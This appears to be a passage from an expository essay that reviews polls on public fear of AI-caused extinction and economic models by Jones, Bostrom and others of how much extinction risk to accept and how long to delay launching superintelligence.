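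Because people could choose at most three threats, the 16% leaves out anyone who thought AI quite likely to end humanity, but less likely than war, climate change and disease. In 2023 YouGov instead asked how concerned people were about each of nine threats, and AI came fifth. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first, with 66% at least somewhat concerned about each.

Questions about AI alone produce much higher figures. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports on an October 2025 survey in which 61% of people thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. At least a quarter must have said this of both statements. The two are just about compatible, but the overlap suggests that some respondents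 call almost any statement "somewhat likely".

Politico polled 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September 2026 about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said it would almost certainly happen, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, but more people chose "moderate" than either stronger answer, and "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports a higher share a few weeks later, but "could threaten" is weaker than "will destroy", so the higher share does not prove that fear was growing.

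Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025) reports that 46% of Americans thought a nuclear war involving their country was likely within ten years. This is lower than the 63% from the Politico question, but it doesn't show that people worry more about AI. Respondents to the nuclear question had to judge whether war was likely by a deadline, while the Politico question had neither limit.

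Surveys that ask about fears in general rank AI and war closer together. In Chapman University's 2026 survey, Americans' top fear was corrupt officials, as it is every year, followed by another world war and then AI "harming the political process", according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The AI question was about politics, though, and few people who fear for elections are thinking of extinction. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of more than 18,000 people surveyed in 15 countries placed AI development among their main concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of rivalry between states. The most negative views of AI came from the United States and Canada, and the most positive from Nigeria.

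People who believe that AI could end humanity don't always treat the risk as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. About 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern for extinction in general. Asked directly, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When a later group ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

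People's answers also change with events. In Britain, YouGov found that the share who considered nuclear war one of the most likely causes of extinction rose from 43% in January 2022 to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the figures for other causes hardly moved. The Politico poll took place while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news, which may have affected its figures. The longer-term trend differs by political leaning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals after 2023 but stayed at about 45% among conservatives.

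## Economic models of how much AI risk to accept

Even people who agree about whose lives count need a way to weigh a chance of extinction against higher living standards, longer lives or fewer wars. Economists build models that convert all of these into a single quantity, then look for the choice that maximizes it. The acceptable risk in published models ranges from almost none to a 97% chance of killing everyone, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

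### Faster growth with a yearly chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people rich but may kill them all. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year carries a chance δ that humanity dies out. After *T* years society switches the AI off, and any survivors keep their new standard of living for good. Expected welfare is proportional to

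e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*),

where *c* is consumption after *T* years of growth and *u*(*c*) is utility, the wellbeing a person gets from a year at that level. Being dead counts as zero.

One more year with the AI brings extra growth of *g* but puts everyone's future at risk with probability δ. It is worth having as long as

δ × *v* < *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Economists often value the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so Jones sets *v* at 6.

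As people get richer, *v* rises, because life becomes better while an extra dollar adds less to it. How fast it rises depends on the shape of the utility function. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and *v* grows by *g* every year. Society should then stop when 6 + *gT* equals *g*/δ, which gives

*T* = 1/δ − *v*/*g*,

with *v* at its starting value. If the yearly risk is 1% and growth is 10%, *T* is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is about one in three. Jones reports the same figures. The table adds two other yearly risks to the two that he considers.

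| Yearly risk of extinction | Best time to run the AI | Total risk of extinction | Consumption multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years | 50% | 1.2 million |
| 1% | 40 years | 33% | 55 |
| 1.5% | 7 years | 10% | 2 |
| 2% | 0 years | 0% | 1 |

Society runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% but never starts if it is 2%, and Jones describes both values as "completely made up". In the top row, a safer AI leads to a higher total risk of extinction, because society runs it for much longer. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk that society accepts under the formula approaches 63%. Few people would think that a good use of a safer AI, which is a reason to doubt logarithmic utility at very high levels of wealth.

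### Why the value of extra wealth matters so much

Economists describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a number γ. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, utility in Jones's model is

*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*.

Today's utility is 6, and greater wealth cannot raise it above 7. The value of a year of life becomes 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. At a yearly risk of 1%, society should therefore run the AI for 4.5 years instead of 40 and accept a total risk of 4% instead of 33%. With a γ of 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

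The same curve implies that rich and poor people should disagree about whether to run the AI. At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, running it is worth the risk only while *v* is below 5. The average American's *v* is above that, so they would never switch it on. Someone who consumes half as much has a *v* of 2.5 and would run it for about five years, accepting a 10% chance of extinction. A single global decision would therefore impose one group's choice on the other.

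Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or makes everyone infinitely rich. With a γ of 2, winning would raise utility from 6 to 7, so without any other source of growth, the gamble would be worthwhile only if the risk were below one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would gradually bring people part of that benefit anyway, which halves the limit to 7%. *The AI Dilemma*, a 2024 forum post in which Houlden extends Jones's model, also finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. Houlden's version lets society pause for safety work. Houlden later corrected the code, and the new results showed that some pause is best in cases the original table had missed.

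With a γ of 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. Present-day data cannot show which value is right within his model, because he fits every curve to the same value of life today. The curves differ in how good life would be at many times today's consumption, which nobody has experienced.

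### Why longer lives push the limit back up

AI might also cure diseases. The next table shows the highest one-time extinction risk that Jones finds acceptable in four cases. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. In the columns with longer lives, AI halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
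|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than greater wealth. Each further increase in wealth improves a year of life by less, while a longer life adds whole years as good as the others. Someone who thinks AI will mostly bring cheaper goods should therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects it to slow ageing.

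For people who put more weight on the distant future, Jones finds that the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI does not lengthen lives, because there is more to lose, but rises above 90% if AI halves the death rate. The calculation holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. If instead the same number of people were born each year and lived twice as long, the population would only double, but a planner who added up everyone's wellbeing would still accept a 50% chance of extinction. Accepting such high risks depends on treating a larger future population as compensation for possible extinction.

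Jones also treats a disaster certain to kill 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones accepts that many people regard the 10% chance that everyone dies as worse, and counting it as worse would lower the limits in the table.

Both of these models treat the danger as fixed, but society could pay to reduce it. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) examines that option. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of consumption. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of national income a year is worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing. The argument is weakest on how much the spending would reduce the risk. If $1,000 per person lowered the risk from 1% to 0.98%, the benefit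 would be $2,000 per person. If it lowered the risk only to 0.995%, the benefit would be $500, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

### Bostrom's 97% rule

Bostrom leaves consumption aside and counts years of life for people who are already alive. His comparison of superintelligence with heart surgery rests on a very simple rule. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Average remaining life would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

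(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%.

The rule allows high risks even if the 1,400 years are far from certain. If a successful launch had only an even chance of bringing them, and otherwise left people with 40 years, the limit would still be 94%. It would fall to 25% if the chance were one in a hundred. In a more modest case that Bostrom himself gives, superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, and the limit is 33%.

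How much people value distant years matters more. Many decision-makers discount the future, counting a year of life for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a choice between launching now and never launching. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

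| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Life after superintelligence is twice as good | 72% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% |

For the last row, Bostrom assumes that the value of a life rises with the 0.74 power of its length in discounted, quality-adjusted years, a typical figure from health economics. He observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Under his formula that bet isn't worth taking, but a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of twice as much life, which many people would surely refuse as well. If the value of additional years declined faster, the limit would be lower still. Estimates based on ordinary lifespans are also a weak guide to how people would value the thousandth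 year.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Launching now and never launching are not the only choices. In a second model, Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk over time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it, and let *r* be the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. Expected years of life are greatest if people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

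(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

His value for *m*₀ is 2.5% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. At that point, another year of waiting would cut the risk by about two percentage points. During that year, 2.5% of people would die, about four-fifths of whom would have survived the launch, so the gain and the loss are equal.

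The next table shows the best delay at that rate of safety progress, with figures from the forum version of Bostrom's paper. Each row again adds an assumption.

| | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good afterwards | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
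| Diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. It is shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

The model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but Bostrom's own count of daily deaths comes to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model's figure is higher because it spreads each person's chance of dying evenly over time, whereas most people are young and will die decades from now. For a short delay, the number of people who would actually die during it matters most. With the real death rate, the formula puts the launch at about 6% risk instead of 18.6%. From a starting risk of 20%, the best delay would then be closer to a decade than to eight months, even allowing for a rising death rate as people now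 alive age.

Bostrom also expects safety progress to be uneven. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, but afterwards they can study it directly and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, safety work after that point reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, then more slowly. Those first 16 months roughly halve the risk. Bostrom summarises the best plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since it often includes a pause of a few months or years at that stage.

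Tests could make the pause more useful. When each test gives some evidence of how dangerous a system is, the best plan is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The benefit disappears if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

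### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date differs between people. Suppose one person expects to live another 10 years and another expects 60. With the same rate of safety progress and all years counting equally, under Bostrom's formula the first should favour a launch once the risk falls to 48%, while the second should wait until it falls to 13%. People who are sick, poor or unhappy should also favour an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

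Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this usually favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for the odds of success to improve. He also considers an opposing view, that a life is complete at about 70 years, so the young would have more to lose from a failed launch and older people would have little to gain from a successful one. He rejects this view because people who tire of life at 80 may do so because of illness and loneliness, not because they have had enough years. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

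That study supports the claim that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's. An 80-year-old may care more about a grandchild's next 70 years than about a small chance of living for centuries. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so such concerns might roughly cancel out. But they would cancel only if the stakes were similar. A failed launch would take many more years from the grandchild than from the grandparent, though a successful one could save a grandparent who would have died before a later launch.

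### Criticisms of Bostrom's paper

Bostrom considers only people now alive, sets aside the survival of humanity as a separate question, and leaves out possibilities that most readers would find outlandish, such as artificial minds with moral status. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could backfire. Development might move to military projects or less careful countries, chips might pile up and make later progress more sudden, or a temporary ban might become permanent. In the version on his website, he calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls this only "plausible".

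Haggstrom's reading of the paper as a case for acceleration nevertheless has support in its results. In one of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker can speed up development before AGI arrives. In one scenario, AGI would normally take 20 years, and launching it today would carry a 99% risk of extinction. The best plan is still to launch more than nine years early, when the risk would be about 32% at the model's rates of progress. If nobody could speed up development, the best plan would be to launch after about 21 years, at a risk of about 19%. The paper therefore implies, at least from the point of view it adopts, that gaining a decade justifies 13 extra percentage points of extinction risk, and people who find that abhorrent are not misreading it.

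Readers of the Bostrom paper on the forum objected to that point of view. One argued that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives, because they also want their children to do well, the world to continue, and to live in a world they understand. Counting healthy years also implies that a social planner may order the surgery whatever the patient prefers, though patients who decide for themselves may still want an analysis of the odds. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the view as correct or as his overall position, but that it was worth working out because it could be one part of a more complex ethics.

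Another reader thought it unreasonable to give much weight to a view that doesn't care whether humanity has a future. By the same reasoning, the reader argued, earlier generations should have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and humanity might not have survived. The reader also objected that the paper states some conclusions, such as the claim that surgery is the appropriate comparison, without the condition they depend on. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, and that he had explored the opposite view in earlier papers. His first point describes budgets fairly, but caring less about future generations is different from not caring at all, and even a modest weight on them can change the result. If people valued humanity's survival as much as 100 more years of life for each person now alive,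 the rule would become (1 − *x*) × 1,500 > 140, and the limit would fall from 97% to 91%. At a value of 10,000 years per person, it would fall to about 12%.

One reader feared a future worse than extinction, in which the powerful made AI obey them alone and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a future lasted 1,400 years and were as bad as the good future is good, launching would be worthwhile only if the good future were more likely than the terrible one by about three percentage points. If the terrible future were three times as bad as the good one is good, the good future would need to be more than three times as likely. Another reader answered that machines would remove the economic reason for servitude, but the first replied that rulers might still enjoy dominating people. Bostrom's calculation includes no probability for this outcome, so it cannot show that the gamble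 is good for people now alive.

Finally, some respondents asked whether anyone needs superintelligence to avoid death. Cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, might offer some people a chance without endangering everyone. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in slowing ageing would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up such research, which would be a reason to pause late in development instead of now.

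### When waiting means living with the risk of war

Delay also leaves people exposed to war. In a minimalist model from 2021, which Bostrom cites, the only goal is to give humanity the best chance of surviving. People face a constant yearly risk of extinction, λ₀, until they launch superintelligence, while safety work lowers the risk of the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the launch risk falls fast enough to make up for the background risk.

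In the original model, superintelligence ends the background risk completely. Bostrom's formula makes it possible to drop that assumption. If λ₁ is the yearly risk that remains afterwards, the highest launch risk worth accepting is

(λ₀ − λ₁) / (λ₀ + *r*).

The table shows the results if war is the only background danger and safety work removes 10% of the launch risk each year.

| Yearly risk that war ends humanity | Superintelligence removes the risk | Superintelligence halves it | Superintelligence leaves it unchanged |
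|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 2% | 16% | 8.0% | 0% |

Whether superintelligence would lower the risk of war therefore matters as much as the size of that risk. If it would leave the risk unchanged, even a high risk of war is no reason to accept any risk from launching it. If it would make war more likely, the risk of war is a reason not to launch it.

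The yearly risks in the table are also much higher than most estimates of extinction by war. The superforecasters' 0.074% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 comes to about 0.001% a year. Eliminating that risk would justify accepting a launch risk of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Eliminating the risk from engineered pathogens, which Ord puts at 3.3% over a century, would justify about 0.3%. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can hardly cite nuclear war as a reason to accept a launch risk of several per cent, unless they think a war would often ruin humanity's future without killing everyone.

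For people now alive, the calculation should count everyone a war would kill. The top of Hellman's range is a 0.5% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war. If such a war would kill 79% of people, the average person's yearly chance of dying in it is about 0.4%. Adding this to Bostrom's model, with all years counting equally, gives the following limits.

| What superintelligence removes | Highest acceptable launch risk |
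|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| The risk of nuclear war only | 2.9% |
| Most ageing and disease only | 18% |
| Both | 21% |

Even a fairly high risk of war adds only about three percentage points, because far more people die of ageing and disease. Using the real death rate would shrink ageing's contribution to about 6% but barely change war's. If the risk of war were 0.02% a year, the bottom of Hellman's range, it would justify a launch risk of only about 0.1%.

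War has a larger effect on the 1,400-year life expectancy itself. If people stopped ageing but still faced a 0.4% yearly chance of dying in a nuclear war, their life expectancy would be about 214 years. The longest lives Bostrom considers would therefore require lasting peace as well as a cure for ageing.

In the simple survival model, if safety work stops making progress (*r* = 0) and superintelligence would remove the background risk, the acceptable launch risk rises to 100%, because a constant yearly risk would eventually kill everyone. This result assumes that nothing except superintelligence would ever lower the yearly risk.

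A government may also face more danger than humanity does. If its yearly risk of destruction is 1% and humanity's is 0.1%, the government would launch once the risk from AI fell to 8.7%, but humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 0.9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from AI from 15% to 8% could then lead that government to launch immediately, years before it otherwise would.

### Whether faster growth can make the world safer

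Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to technology in general. They start from the claim that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end in lasting safety or in catastrophe. If the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, slowing progress does not help, because people spend longer at each dangerous stage.

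Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.2% yearly risk of disaster before reaching safety. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 9.5%. If technology stopped advancing during this stage, disaster would eventually become almost certain.

In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that faster growth could shorten the period in which a society is advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to protect itself well. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and safety more, so they should spend a larger share of their income on preventing disasters. In Jones's models, the value of life also rises with income, but there it is a reason to stop the AI, because the AI causes the danger.

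Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat transition risk separately, and speed affects it differently. If humanity must make ten discoveries and each carries a 1% risk whenever it happens, the total risk is 9.6% at any speed. But if haste makes each discovery more dangerous, faster progress raises the total. The invented figures below combine both kinds of risk, assuming that each doubling of speed halves the accumulated risk from waiting but quadruples the risk from the discoveries.

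| Speed of progress | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Half the normal speed | 35% |
| Normal speed | 26% |
| Twice the normal speed | 39% |

Going faster is safer only up to a point, and nobody has measured where that point is. The argument for speed also fits nuclear weapons rather poorly, because their danger depends on arsenals, treaties and relations between governments at least as much as on technology. Decades of technical progress since 1949 have not ended that danger. Faster growth would shorten humanity's exposure to nuclear war only if some later technology, or the wealth it brought, led governments to give up the weapons or made them useless.

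### A single planner with known odds

All of these models have one decision-maker who can choose when to launch. Tan's *The Suicide Region* instead models the race between the United States and China, which are speeding up their work on AGI even though standard investment theory predicts delay when a project is very uncertain. In this game, each side may act early to stop the other from getting there first. Suppose launching now carries a 30% risk, and a few more years of work would reduce it to 15%. A country that could decide for everyone might wait. But if a country is sure that its rival will launch today, waiting leaves its own people facing the same 30% risk and gives the rival the gains from being first. Both countries may then launch at a risk that neither would have chosen alone.

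The models also depend on probabilities that nobody knows. In Jones's logarithmic case, society should run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%. If the two values are equally likely and nobody can learn which is right, the best time is about seven and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 11%. That is too short if the risk is 1% and too long if it is 2%, so evidence about the real risk could be worth a great deal. Of these models, only Bostrom's version with safety tests includes a way to get it.

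Finally, the simplest versions compare only launching and waiting, although people could use the wait to reduce the other dangers. A treaty that cut the yearly risk of extinction by war from 1% to 0.5% would lower the highest acceptable launch risk from 8.7% to 4.5%, because waiting would be less dangerous. Medical progress would have a similar effect in Bostrom's calculations. In one scenario with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about 6 years at today's death rates, but 18 years if medicine has already lowered death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence.
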